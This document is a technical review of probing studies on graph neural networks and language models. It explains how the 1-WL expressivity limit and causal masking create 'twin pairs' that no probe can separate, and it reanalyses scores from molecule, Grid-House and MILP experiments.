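Researchers who probed graph networks in these years knew about the 1-WL limit and usually cited it, but they still reported high scores for rings in molecules and for four-node cycles, which message-passing networks can't count in general. None of these scores conflicts with the theorem. The molecule inputs already contained part of the answer, and the dataset for four-node cycles had so few kinds of graph that much simpler features were enough to predict the count.

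### Rings in molecules

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) write in *Probing Graph Representations* that if a network is only as powerful as 1-WL, the information needed to distinguish graphs that only stronger tests can separate is "provably not encoded". They probed six kinds of network for chemical properties but didn't use this limit to predict which probes should fail.

The networks had learned to predict an energy gap from a molecule's atoms and bonds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on 100,000 molecules and tested them on 20,000 others. Most probes tested for functional groups, small arrangements of atoms with a characteristic chemistry. One is the aromatic ring, a ring of atoms that share some of their electrons, such as the six carbon atoms of benzene.

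The score for these probes is AUC, the percent chance that a probe ranks a random molecule with the group above a random molecule without it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect probe scores 100. The "raw features" in the table are the sum of the atoms' input features, with no network involved.

| Probe's input | Aromatic ring | Benzene | Bicyclic group | Average of ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
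| Raw features | 97.2 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| GCN (message passing) | 99.3 | 98.1 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| GIN (message passing) | 96.1 | 87.6 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
| Four graph transformers | 99.8 to 100.0 | 99.5 to 100.0 | 95.5 to 99.0 | 96.5 to 99.6 |

The input features record, among other things, whether each atom is part of a ring. Akhondzadeh and colleagues give this as the reason a network that can't tell a six-node ring from two triangles could still score 99.3 for rings. The raw features scored 97.2 without using any bonds, and GIN scored slightly lower than that.

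This leaks information about rings into the input. Whoever prepares the data has to look at the whole molecule to decide which atoms are in rings, and the network receives the result as a feature of each atom. The theorem still holds, but it now applies to graphs with labelled ring atoms, and 1-WL can distinguish many more of these than it could without the labels.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't mention a feature that marks aromatic atoms. The sum of such a feature over a molecule's atoms would be zero exactly when the molecule had no aromatic ring, so a linear probe should have scored almost 100. The actual score of 97.2 suggests that either the features had no such label or the probe didn't make full use of it. Benzene is a better test of what the network adds, since the raw features scored 83.5 on it and GCN scored 98.1.

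Labelling the ring atoms doesn't show how the rings are connected. Decalin has two six-atom rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbon atoms, all in rings, and 1-WL gives them the same colours. They are therefore a twin pair for the property of having two rings that share a bond.

If that is what "bicyclic" means here, the scores fit the theorem quite well. GCN beat the raw features by only half a point on bicyclic groups, while the graph transformers, which also receive encodings of position and structure, did much better. The fit is only suggestive, because the transformers beat GCN on all the other groups too.

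### Scores that vary within the same limit

The theorem applies equally to trained and untrained networks, but training changed the probe scores. For functional groups, the average AUC for GCN was 90.5 with random weights and 92.5 after training. For GIN, it fell from 89.7 to 79.9. Three of the four transformers also scored slightly lower after training. Their scores with random weights were already so high that they left little room for improvement.

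Small design choices mattered even more. In another experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained networks on a smaller set of molecules and added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The connections raised GIN's average score from 72 to 95 and its aromatic ring score from 86 to 100. Residual connections don't change which molecules collide, so the whole gain came from information the architecture could already hold. In theory, GIN separates graphs at least as well as GCN, but it did worse on every functional group in the main experiment.

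They also isolated one group at a time. They took molecules that contained the group, replaced it with hydrogen, and subtracted the altered molecule's vector from the original's. For the nitro group, these differences pointed in similar directions in both GCN and GraphGPS, one of the transformers. A linear probe distinguished original from altered molecules with an AUC of 0.99 on both networks.

Pairing the molecules controls for the rest of the structure, which improves on random samples, but it doesn't control for the group's own atoms. A nitro group has one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms, so every altered molecule has two fewer oxygen atoms than its original, and a network can detect that without recognising the group. Twin pairs remove this kind of clue because they have the same atoms with the same colours.

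### Comparing vectors with the test's colours

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning*, used the Weisfeiler-Leman procedure itself as the thing to probe for. Their method has no trained probe:

1. For each pair of graphs, calculate the cosine similarity of their vectors (the cosine of the angle between them).
2. For the same pair, calculate the overlap between the colours that the Weisfeiler-Leman procedure gives their nodes.
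3. For each graph, rank all the others by each measure and calculate how well the rankings agree.

On the MUTAG molecules, when nodes started with random vectors, GCN scored 15.69 and an MLP that ignores the edges scored 2.62. These numbers appear to be rank correlations multiplied by 100, so even GCN's agreement was weak. When nodes started with real atom features, GCN's score fell to 4.78 and ChebNet had the highest score, 18.19.

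Zhao and colleagues' method measures how closely the similarities between a network's graph vectors follow the distinctions the network can make in principle. A low score doesn't show that the network has lost structural information. It may still separate every pair of graphs but arrange them differently, and Subramonian and colleagues found that training does rearrange them around the task. A high score can't show that the network represents a property beyond its provable limits, because the two graphs in a twin pair have the same colours and the same vector, and so count as perfectly similar on both measures.

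### Squares in Grid-House

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark called Grid-House, which tests whether a network can combine two patterns. Each graph has a random background attached to a 3×3 grid of nodes, a "house" (a square with a triangle for a roof), or both. The network has to predict whether the graph contains both.

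In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2025) trained GCN, GIN and GAT on their own 2,000-graph version of Grid-House. They trained each network 20 times, kept the most accurate one, and used linear probes to look for properties such as density, path length and the numbers of triangles and squares. A square is any cycle of four nodes. A house has one and a grid has four, so a graph with both has five, and a network could solve the task by checking for five squares.

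The number of squares had the highest R² in nearly every layer after pooling:

| Network | Pooling | Test accuracy | Squares, best layer | Squares, last layer | Triangles, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Maximum | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| GCN with a penalty on large weights | Maximum | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| GIN | Mean | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GAT | Maximum | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

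Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues conclude that the networks solve the task through "the computation of the *number of squares* in the graph". They know about the 1-WL limit and cite Garg and colleagues on properties that GCN can't compute. They then describe GIN and GAT as more aware of global structure, although the same limit applies to both. As a control, they probed with randomised labels and got lower scores, but this doesn't rule out that the probes detected something correlated with the number of squares.

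GAT was right 97% of the time, so the nodes must have started with different features, though the description of the dataset lists none. GAT replaces each node's vector with a weighted average of its own vector and its neighbours', so if all the nodes had started with the same value, it could only have guessed. If the feature was each node's number of neighbours, the 1-WL limit still applies, because 1-WL computes that number in its first round. Random numbers or a fixed numbering of the nodes would leak information that 1-WL does not use.

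### Simpler features that predict the squares

(The calculations from here on are this report's own, except where they name a source.)

There is no need for a leak to explain these scores. Grid-House has only three kinds of graph, and each kind has a fixed number of squares, so anything that separates the three kinds also gives the number of squares. Suppose that a vector contains two yes-or-no features, one for the grid and one for the house. Then

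squares = 4 × (grid present) + 1 × (house present)

in every graph, and a linear probe can score a perfect 1. The network has a good reason to learn these two features, because the task is to say whether both shapes are present.

It could also do well without recognising either shape. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so for any connected graph,

edges − nodes + 1

is the number of edges you would have to remove to leave a tree. Call this the *loop count*. If the background is a tree and a single edge attaches each shape to it, the loop count depends only on the shapes:

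| Shapes in the graph | Squares | Loop count | Squares predicted by the best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 2 | 1.36 |
| Grid | 4 | 4 | 3.27 |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 5.18 |

A message-passing network can easily compute the number of edges minus the number of nodes. Each node halves its number of neighbours and subtracts 1, and the network sums the results. If half the graphs contain both shapes and each shape appears alone in a quarter of them, the straight line has an R² of 0.93, the same as the best score for GIN. The class label alone, which any accurate network must represent, gives an R² of 0.58.

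The loop count also solves the task, since it exceeds 5 only when both shapes are present. Under these assumptions, counting squares is sufficient for telling the classes apart but not necessary, although Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues call it "necessary and sufficient."

The paper by Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues supports only some of these assumptions. The backgrounds are Barabási-Albert graphs, which grow one node at a time, with each new node bringing a fixed number of edges. That number is adjustable, as the code for a similar benchmark in DGL's *Synthetic graph datasets* shows, and the graph is a tree only if it is set to 1. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues write that their backgrounds can't contain four-node cycles, which is guaranteed only at that setting. They don't say how many edges attach each shape, or how many of the graphs with one shape have a house. The share with a house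 has fairly little effect on the R², which is 0.89 if 30% of the single-shape graphs have one and 0.96 if 70% do.

Under the same assumptions, the theorem doesn't rule out representing the number of squares on this dataset. Two graphs with the same 1-WL colour counts have the same number of nodes and edges, so they have the same loop count, and therefore the same shapes and number of squares. Grid-House therefore contains no twin pairs for the number of squares, and the score ceiling for a network that reaches the full power of 1-WL is 1. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues are right that the number of squares is linearly available in these vectors, but this doesn't show that the networks computed it by counting squares.

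They also found that the score for triangles drops towards the last layer while the score for squares stays high, and took this as a sign that the networks, GIN especially, isolate the property that matters. The loop count predicts the same pattern:

| What the probe can read | R² for squares | R² for triangles |
|---|---|---|
| The class label | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| The loop count | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| The true number of squares | 1.00 | 0.01 |
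| GIN, last layer | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GCN with a penalty on large weights, last layer | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Both networks are closer to the loop count than to the true number of squares. I think this is weak evidence, because noise in a genuine count of squares would also lower its score. The table shows that a simple correlate is enough to produce these results, but not that the networks used it.

### What the pooling step lets through

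Pooling complicates the loop-count explanation, because none of these networks added up its node vectors. GIN averaged them. The easiest thing for it to keep is therefore the average number of neighbours, which mixes the loop count with the size of the graph:

average number of neighbours = 2 + 2 × (loop count − 1) / nodes.

For the range of graph sizes that Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues give, a linear fit to this average gives an R² of 0.72 for squares, well below the 0.87 they measured just after GIN's pooling step. A probe that could also use 1/nodes would reach 0.90.

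It isn't clear how much information about graph size GIN's averaged vectors contain. The probe for the number of nodes scored only 0.12, but the probe for density scored 0.50, and in graphs that are almost trees, density depends mostly on the number of nodes. The loop count could explain GIN's score only if the vectors contain enough information about size.

GCN and GAT used maximum pooling, which keeps the largest value of each entry across all the nodes. This can't add values across nodes, but it can show that some node has a particular kind of neighbourhood. The centre of a grid has four neighbours, each with at least three neighbours, and a small random tree will rarely contain such a node. These two networks therefore seem more likely to recognise the grid and the house separately than to count loops.

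### Early layers and brain scans

Before pooling, the network has a vector for each node but none for the whole graph. To probe these layers for properties of the whole graph, Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues sorted the node vectors by length, joined them end to end, and padded the result with zeros so that every graph gave the same number of entries.

The probing method itself reveals the number of nodes, because it equals the number of places not padded with zeros. On ClinTox, a set of 1,491 drug molecules, probes decoded the number of atoms from GIN's early layers with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00, which fell to 0.41 after pooling. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues noticed that such basic properties were easy to decode from the early layers for molecules but less so for brain scans, and suggested that the difference reflects the brain's greater complexity. The padding is a simpler explanation for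 the high scores on molecules.

They were less sure about the properties of single nodes. On Grid-House they had expected the early layers to highlight how many of a node's neighbours are joined to one another and how well connected those neighbours are. Instead the probes did best on the number of neighbours and on PageRank, a related measure of importance. The authors write that they "were not fully able to confirm" their hypothesis.

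The ClinTox results also show how much a score for squares depends on the data. GIN scored up to 0.93 on Grid-House but 0.00 in every layer on ClinTox, probably because few drug molecules contain a ring of four atoms.

Correlates matter more when people use a probe to learn about the world. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish brain scans of 528 people with autism from those of 571 people without it. Each scan became a graph whose edges join brain regions with related activity. The number of triangles was consistently among the easiest properties to decode, followed by two measures that depend on the number of edges. The team suggests that the triangles may reflect the unusually dense local connections that other researchers have reported in autism, and says that neuroscientists should examine the results.

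The number of triangles in a graph correlates strongly with the density of its edges. If edges fall at random, the expected number of triangles grows with the cube of the density, so 10% more edges means about 33% more triangles. A probe for triangles could therefore score well on a network that had learned only the overall density, and the score would be no evidence that the network represents local structure.

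### Graphs that would tell the explanations apart

Testing whether a network counts squares requires graphs in which the other clues stay the same. Twin pairs do this completely, and it is easy to build them from Grid-House:

1. Make two copies of a graph that has both a grid and a house, and join the copies with an edge between matching background nodes. This is the first twin.
2. For the second twin, start from the first and remove the edge that forms the floor of each house.
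3. Join the left end of each missing floor to the right end of the other one.

Every node still has the same number of neighbours of the same kinds, so 1-WL can't separate the graphs. Both are connected and have the same number of nodes, edges and triangles. But the first has ten squares and the second has eight, because the floors no longer close the squares in the houses.

If each node's only starting feature is its number of neighbours, a probe can do no better than predict nine every time, so R² on a collection of such pairs can be at most 0. A network that counted squares would score 1. A score above 0 would suggest a leak, perhaps in the unknown features that GAT needed.

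These twins can show that a network doesn't count squares, but not what it does instead. For that, a researcher could replace the house with other shapes that have five nodes and six edges:

| Replacement for the house | Squares | Triangles | Loop count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles that share a corner | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The house itself | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two nodes, each joined to the same three others | 3 | 0 | 2 |

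A message-passing network can tell these three shapes apart, so the theorem doesn't determine the result. If a probe trained on Grid-House gave about the same answer for all three, it would probably be tracking the loop count. If its answers fell for both replacements, it would more likely be responding to the house. Only answers that rose from the first row to the last would support the claim that it tracks squares, and only for shapes like these. Researchers could run this test without retraining the networks or probes.

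## 2026: a direct test with graphs the encoder cannot separate

On ordinary graphs like those in Grid-House, a correlate can look like a property the network cannot represent. In 2026, Jahin and colleagues probed networks that turn optimisation problems into vectors, and compared the scores on twin pairs with those on ordinary graphs. They also proved that the 1-WL limit applies to networks that use attention, although many people had hoped attention would overcome it.

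### Optimisation problems as graphs

In a mixed-integer linear program, the goal is to minimize a linear function of several variables, some of which must be whole numbers, subject to linear constraints. Researchers represent the program as a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint. An edge joins each variable to every constraint it appears in, and the edge's weight is the variable's coefficient in that constraint.

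People train networks on such graphs to predict, for example, whether a problem has any solution. *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a twin pair for this property. Both problems have six variables, each 0 or 1, and six constraints, each requiring two of the variables to add up to 1. With constraints in place of edges, the first problem links its variables in the same ring as before, and the second links them in the same two triangles. Alternating 0s and 1s around the ring satisfies every constraint in the first problem. The second has no solution, because adding up the constraints of one triangle gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, which is impossible for whole numbers.

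Chen, Liu and colleagues then trained message-passing networks on 1,000 problems of this kind, half of them solvable. Networks of every size failed to tell the solvable problems from the unsolvable ones, even on the training data. When each node also received a random number, the networks fitted the data perfectly. Every problem used the same list of random numbers, so the numbers worked much like node identifiers.

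### Why attention stays within the limit

With global attention, each node receives a weighted sum of the vectors of all nodes, not just its neighbours, and the weights depend on the vectors. Jahin and colleagues studied encoders that combine global attention, cross-attention (in which variables attend to constraints and constraints to variables), message passing and pooling. They proved that if 1-WL can't separate two problems, such an encoder gives them the same vector, whatever its parameters.

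To see why, run 1-WL until the colours settle, and match each node in one graph with a node of the same colour in the other. Matched nodes start with equal vectors, and every step keeps them equal:

- **Attention** depends on the node's own vector and on sums over all the nodes of one type. Both graphs contain the same vectors the same number of times, so the sums are equal.
- **Cross-attention** works the same way but adds a weighted sum over the node's neighbours. Matched nodes have neighbours of the same colours with the same edge weights, or 1-WL would have given them different colours.
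- **Message passing and pooling** fall under the existing theorem.

Global attention in effect connects every node to every other node in both graphs, so it adds nothing that could distinguish them.

A few months earlier, De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026) had proved a similar result in *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* for GraphGPS, a common framework that combines message passing with attention. If all the nodes have the same features and there are no positional encodings, GraphGPS can't distinguish any graphs that 1-WL can't. De Schouwer and colleagues point out that when several earlier papers reported graph transformers that went beyond 1-WL, the extra power came from the encodings, and a good message-passing network with the same encodings could match it.

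The two papers seem to disagree about attention that keeps only the highest-scoring nodes. Jahin and colleagues exclude it from their theorem because it might depend on the order of the nodes, while De Schouwer and colleagues include it in their proof. The disagreement is small, since order matters only when nodes with different vectors tie for the last place kept.

### Checking the twins

Jahin and colleagues built 15 pairs of graphs. Fourteen compare a ring of 4k nodes with k separate rings of four. The other compares a connected graph with a graph in two pieces, where every node in both graphs has three neighbours. They also confirmed that the two graphs in each pair are not isomorphic. Any encoder that ignores node numbering gives isomorphic graphs the same vector, so an isomorphic pair would have seemed to confirm the theorem.

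The test covered ten encoders, six from the family in the theorem and four of independent design. For every pair of graphs that 1-WL cannot separate, all ten gave both graphs the same vector, apart from rounding errors of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. The result held when the full encoder grew from 10,852 to 2,508,292 parameters, when the graphs had up to 800 nodes, and when the pooling changed. The two graphs also matched at each of nine stages inside the encoder, so a probe on an earlier layer would do no better. The encoders did produce different vectors for pairs that 1-WL can separate.

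Most of these encoders had random weights. The theorem covers all weights, but as an experiment this is weak, because Wang and Zhang had found that training can separate pairs that an untrained network merges. Jahin and colleagues therefore also trained the full encoder, together with a classifier, to tell the members of each pair apart. If the classifier gives both twins the same probability p of being the connected graph, its average penalty on the pair is

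−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

This loss is lowest when p is one half, where it equals ln 2 (about 0.693147). Over five runs, the training loss settled at ln 2 to six decimal places. With random-walk encodings added to the input, it fell to about 0.0008.

So far, all the nodes in the twin graphs had identical features, which is not the case in real problems. Jahin and colleagues repeated the test with features typical of four standard kinds of problem, and the vectors still matched. However, their rule for placing the features is wrong as stated. They write that if all the nodes on each side of a graph have one colour, any assignment of features can be copied across the matching without breaking the collision. A ring of eight and two rings of four are a counterexample when one node in each graph is marked. In the ring of eight, two nodes lie two steps from the mark, with one route to each, while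 the marked ring of four has only one such node, with two routes to it. 1-WL detects this difference in its second round. The results still hold because the team reran 1-WL after adding the features. Using a pattern that repeats every four nodes around both graphs would also have preserved the collision.

### The probe experiment

Jahin and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained linear and MLP probes to predict several graph properties, including the number of connected components. They used 300 random problems and a separate set of colliding graphs.

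| Graphs | Added encoding | Variance of component count | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | None | 0.22 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |
| Colliding graphs | None | 26.37 | −0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Colliding graphs | Random-walk | 26.37 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |

The component count's variance was over 100 times larger than on the random problems, so too little variation probably doesn't explain the score of −0.01. The run with random-walk encodings used the same graphs, labels and kind of probe, and the score rose to 0.51, so it is unlikely that the probe was too weak or had too few examples.

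The random problems are a less useful comparison. They show that a probe can learn something about the component count from these encoders, but they differ from the colliding graphs in many ways. For instance, the colliding graphs are highly regular, with the same number of neighbours at every node. Without the run that used encodings, the drop from 0.23 to −0.01 couldn't be attributed to collisions.

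A score of 0.23 is also a weak positive control. With a variance of 0.22, the probe's typical error fell only from about 0.47 components to 0.41. The component count is also a property that these encoders cannot represent, yet the probe partly decoded it. Jahin and colleagues don't discuss how. Two random graphs rarely get the same representation, so the theorem still allows the encoder to represent properties that correlate with the component count. One candidate is the number of isolated nodes. In a sparse random graph most of the extra components are single nodes without neighbours, and a message-passing network can count those.

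The theorem guaranteed that the probe would fail on the twins, so the score of −0.01 tests the experiment more than the probe. A leak, or twins that the encoder could actually separate, could have raised the score well above zero.

### How high the scores could have been

Jahin and colleagues don't calculate score ceilings for this experiment, but it is possible to estimate them. Suppose that half of the colliding graphs are single rings of 4k nodes and half are k rings of four, with k spread evenly from 2 to 16. The variance of the component count is then 25.3, close to the 26.37 they report. The best possible R² depends on what the vectors reveal:

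| What the vectors reveal | Best possible R² |
|---|---|
| Neither the graph's size nor whether it is connected | 0 |
| Its size only | 0.18 |
| Whether it is connected, but not its size | 0.63 |
| Both | 1 |

As in the earlier example with these rings, the encoders belong in the first row of the table if they use mean pooling and in the second if they use sum pooling. We would expect a score of −0.01 from mean pooling, because the average of the training graphs never exactly matches that of the test graphs. Mean pooling also seems more likely here because it is the last stage in the paper's layer-by-layer test.

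The choice of pooling may also explain why random-walk encodings raised the score only to 0.51. The encodings show whether a node sits in a ring of four, but they are identical for every ring of four. After mean pooling, two rings of four and sixteen rings of four have the same vector. The highest possible score is then 0.63 rather than 1, fairly close to the observed 0.51.

### The other properties

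The team reports the same pattern for the number of four-node cycles and for the spectral gap, a measure of how well connected a graph is. They stress that the probes failed on the colliding graphs even though the targets varied more there, which is true of the component count but not of these two properties. The variance in four-node cycles was 30.33 on the colliding graphs and 32.48 on the random ones, and the variance in the spectral gap was 0.016 and 0.025, respectively. These differences are too small to explain a complete failure, but variance doesn't strengthen the result here as it does for the component count.

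Another target was whether the graph's shortest cycle has at most four nodes. For a yes-or-no property, a variance of 0.02 means about 98% of the random problems had the same answer, so high accuracy on them would not be evidence that the probe worked.

### An accuracy that may be below chance

In a separate test, Jahin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a graph's connectivity from its vector. Without encodings, accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.39 for the six encoders in the main family, which they describe as "near chance". They don't report the number of classes. The description is fair if there were three equally common classes, since chance would be 0.33, but with two it would be 0.50, and all six encoders fell well below that.

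The task seems more likely to have had two classes than three or more. With random-walk encodings, five of the six encoders reached 0.97 to 1.00. If the vectors were mean-pooled, these encodings could show whether a graph was connected but not how many pieces it had, so a task with classes such as "one", "a few" and "many" should have stayed difficult.

If there were two classes, splitting the twins between the training and test sets would explain the low scores. If all 30 graphs from the 15 pairs have the same vector and a random 24 are used for training, the classifier can only learn which label is more common among those 24. Because the two labels are equally common overall, that label is less common in the test set. The expected accuracy is 36%, or 38% if nine graphs are held out instead of six, and both figures fall inside the reported range. This explanation is only a reconstruction,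 but it could be tested by rerunning the experiment with each pair kept together.

The encoder that still failed with random-walk encodings used only message passing. The encodings made its vectors for the twins differ, but the classifier couldn't make good use of the difference.

### Collisions in real problems

Jahin and colleagues are careful not to overstate how well their constructed pairs represent ordinary data. They compared 7,140 pairs of same-sized random problems from each standard family (the number of pairs that 120 problems make) and found no collisions between problems. The 6% to 12% rate mentioned earlier is for collisions between nodes of the same problem. It was highest for set-cover problems (choosing the cheapest groups that together include every item) and lowest for combinatorial auctions (choosing the best set of bids on bundles of goods).

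Problems from practice may contain many more. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark library, 1-WL produces fewer than half as many colours as there are nodes. They gave each node fewer features, which leaves more nodes alike. Problems that people write also often repeat the same block of constraints.

Neither count shows how often this limit would affect a probe. Two variables with the same colour may be truly interchangeable. They then have the same structural properties, and a network loses no information by giving them the same vector. Only same-coloured nodes that differ in the probed property make a twin pair.

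Jahin and colleagues tried adding random-walk encodings, which fail to separate some pairs, and features from a solver, such as each variable's value in the best solution when fractions are allowed. The solver features left the twins' vectors identical in 94% of comparisons. The other 6% show that solver outputs can leak information, because when several solutions are equally good, the one a solver returns may depend on the order of the variables.

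As of December 2026, this appears to be the only published study that trains probes on graphs the network provably cannot distinguish. Other recent work comes close. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) fits a linear probe to every layer of a trained graph network, but the probes predict node class labels rather than a property outside the network's limits. *Neutral-atom quantum features as complementary structural encodings for graph learning* (2026) probes structural encodings for properties such as diameter and the number of cycles. It uses no message passing or attention, so whatever the probe decodes must already be in the encoding. Jahin and colleagues could have used the same control by probing the random-walk encodings alone, averaged over the nodes, to show how much of the 0.51 came from the input and how much from the encoder.

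## What a language model provably cannot hold

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention passes information between tokens, much as messages pass along the edges of a graph. Unlike the nodes of the twin graphs in the earlier experiments, tokens rarely look alike, because the model also receives information about their positions, which works rather like a node identifier. Transformers therefore have few collisions. The most useful kind comes from the order in which the model reads.

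### Text that comes later

Models that generate text use a *causal mask*, which gives every later token an attention weight of zero. In the first layer, a token's vector can only draw on that token and the ones before it. Each higher layer mixes vectors that already have this restriction. The vector at position t therefore depends only on the first t tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes.

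"The old man sat down" and "The old man the boats" share their first three words, but "man" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second, where the old are the crew. A model that reads only left to right computes the same vector at "man" in both sentences, in every layer and for any weights, so they form a twin pair for the part of speech of "man". BERT, which reads in both directions, doesn't have this limit.

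Any prefix with two continuations works the same way. A researcher can make thousands of such pairs by sampling two continuations of each text from a model and keeping the pairs that differ in the property of interest. As with twin graphs, a deterministic probe for a yes-or-no property then scores exactly 50% unless there is a leak or a mistake. For example, the researcher may have read the vector one token too late or averaged the vectors of the whole text. Some models also apply the mask only after the prompt, so early tokens in the prompt receive information from later ones.

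Even the tokenizer can leak information about the text that comes next. It normally turns "then" into one token, so if the model receives "the" as its own token, the next letter is unlikely to be "n". The two texts should therefore have the same tokens up to the probed position, not just the same letters.

In an ordinary collection of text, few long prefixes occur more than once, so the score ceiling is close to 100%. On new text, a probe's highest possible expected score is the average of max(p, 1 − p), as in the word-order experiment. Here p is the chance that a text with a given prefix goes on to have the property.

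### Probes that forecast the next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict tokens two or more places ahead from a single vector in GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time.

The causal mask doesn't prevent a vector from holding a guess about the next words, which are easy to guess after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city". But when the text could continue in more than one way, the vector can't hold which continuation occurs. Pal and colleagues also compared their predictions with the model's own output, which makes success easier to explain. If a model always picks its likeliest next token, the prefix determines the whole continuation, so there are no twin pairs with the same prefix and different continuations, and the ceiling is 100%. If it samples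 tokens according to their probabilities, the random draws happen after it has computed the vector, so no probe can recover them.

When a probe predicts how a text continues from a model's hidden vector, a good baseline is another model that guesses the continuation from the text of the prefix. The vector is computed from the prefix, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the continuation than the prefix does.

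Researchers disagree about why the forecasts are there. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model prepares features at one token because later tokens will need them. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. The paper's experiments used "myopic" training, in which errors at later tokens do not influence what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. The results suggest that small models like GPT-2 do little pre-caching, but that it matters more in larger ones.

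*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 2 in which linear maps predicted tokens several places ahead. At every distance, features that seemed to be pre-cached contributed less to the predictions than features with a direct use, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The task may matter too. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that learned an artificial grammar mainly carried information about the next few tokens, while models that learned to find paths carried a good deal of information about more distant ones.

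This dispute is about how a model prepares its forecasts. Both explanations are compatible with the causal mask, since the model makes every forecast from earlier tokens.

### Single tokens, short windows and missing positions

Before the first attention layer, a token's vector contains no information about the surrounding tokens. In the model that Nikolaou and colleagues analyse, it is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. The word "bank" therefore has the same vector in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", so the two phrases are a twin pair for its meaning. A probe at this stage can be no more accurate than a table that lists the most common answer for each token and position.

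Such a table can still score well, as Voita and Titov's probe did on ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on the sentence either. The embedding layer is therefore a useful baseline for later layers, provided that the researcher is actually reading that layer. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that a common way of extracting vectors from one family of models records them as they enter each block of layers. The first entry is then the embedding layer. In Jiang's own numbering, however, "layer 0" is the output of the first block, where attention has already mixed in context.

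Some models save computation by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens. With a window of w tokens, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains, a token can attend to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. Those tokens' vectors already contain information from further back, so the reach grows with every layer:

greatest reach after L layers = L × (w − 1) tokens.

With an attention window of 4,096 tokens, the representation at a token can depend on text up to 8,190 tokens back after two layers, and up to 131,040 after 32. Two texts of the same length that differ only beyond this distance from the end produce the same representation at their last token. The limit is easiest to test in the early layers, where the distance is shortest, and a single layer with full attention removes it for all the layers above. A probe may still score well on text beyond the limit,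 because documents tend to keep the same subject and language throughout.

A transformer with neither a mask nor position information ignores word order, so it represents "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" identically, as averaged word vectors do. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that such a network cannot count either. Attention weights always add up to 1, so attention, like averaging, depends only on each token's share of the text.

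Few practical language models have this limit. BERT receives each token's position as input, and the causal mask in text generators provides some information about token order. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, removing the position encoding in one set of small models raised the prediction loss only from 3.73 to 3.81.

### Different prompts, different vectors

In the cases so far, either the vector cannot depend on part of the text or the model lacks position information. But a text generator's vector at the last token of a prompt depends on the whole prompt. Using collisions as researchers do for graphs would require pairs of different whole prompts that share this vector. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that, with probability one, no such pairs exist.

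The theorem covers transformers with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per block. The random starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, so that no single value has positive probability. Training can take any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must be *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes them exactly around every point. Common activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic.

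The proof starts with two prompts and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only a few roots. Similarly, a real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. So it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts:

- If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switch off the rest of the network, so that the final vector is just the sum of the token's vector and the position's vector.
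- If they first differ earlier, make one attention head at the last token look almost entirely at the place where they differ.

There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same representation still has zero volume, and random starting weights almost surely fall outside it. Gradient descent almost never maps a region of weights with positive volume to one with zero volume, so the weights almost surely remain outside that set after training.

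von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to each layer separately and stated it as a choice between two cases. Two prompts have the same vector either for all weights or for a set of weights with zero volume. Only the first case is a collision in the sense of a limit on the architecture.

One exact exception occurs in widely used designs. The formal model of Nikolaou and colleagues gives every position its own learned vector, but many recent models use *rotary* encodings, which affect attention only through the distance between tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* proves that if a prompt repeats one token throughout, such a model computes the same vector at every position. All the tokens start with the same vector, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, whatever the attention weights. A prompt of five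 copies of "the" therefore produces the same final vector as a prompt of fifty.

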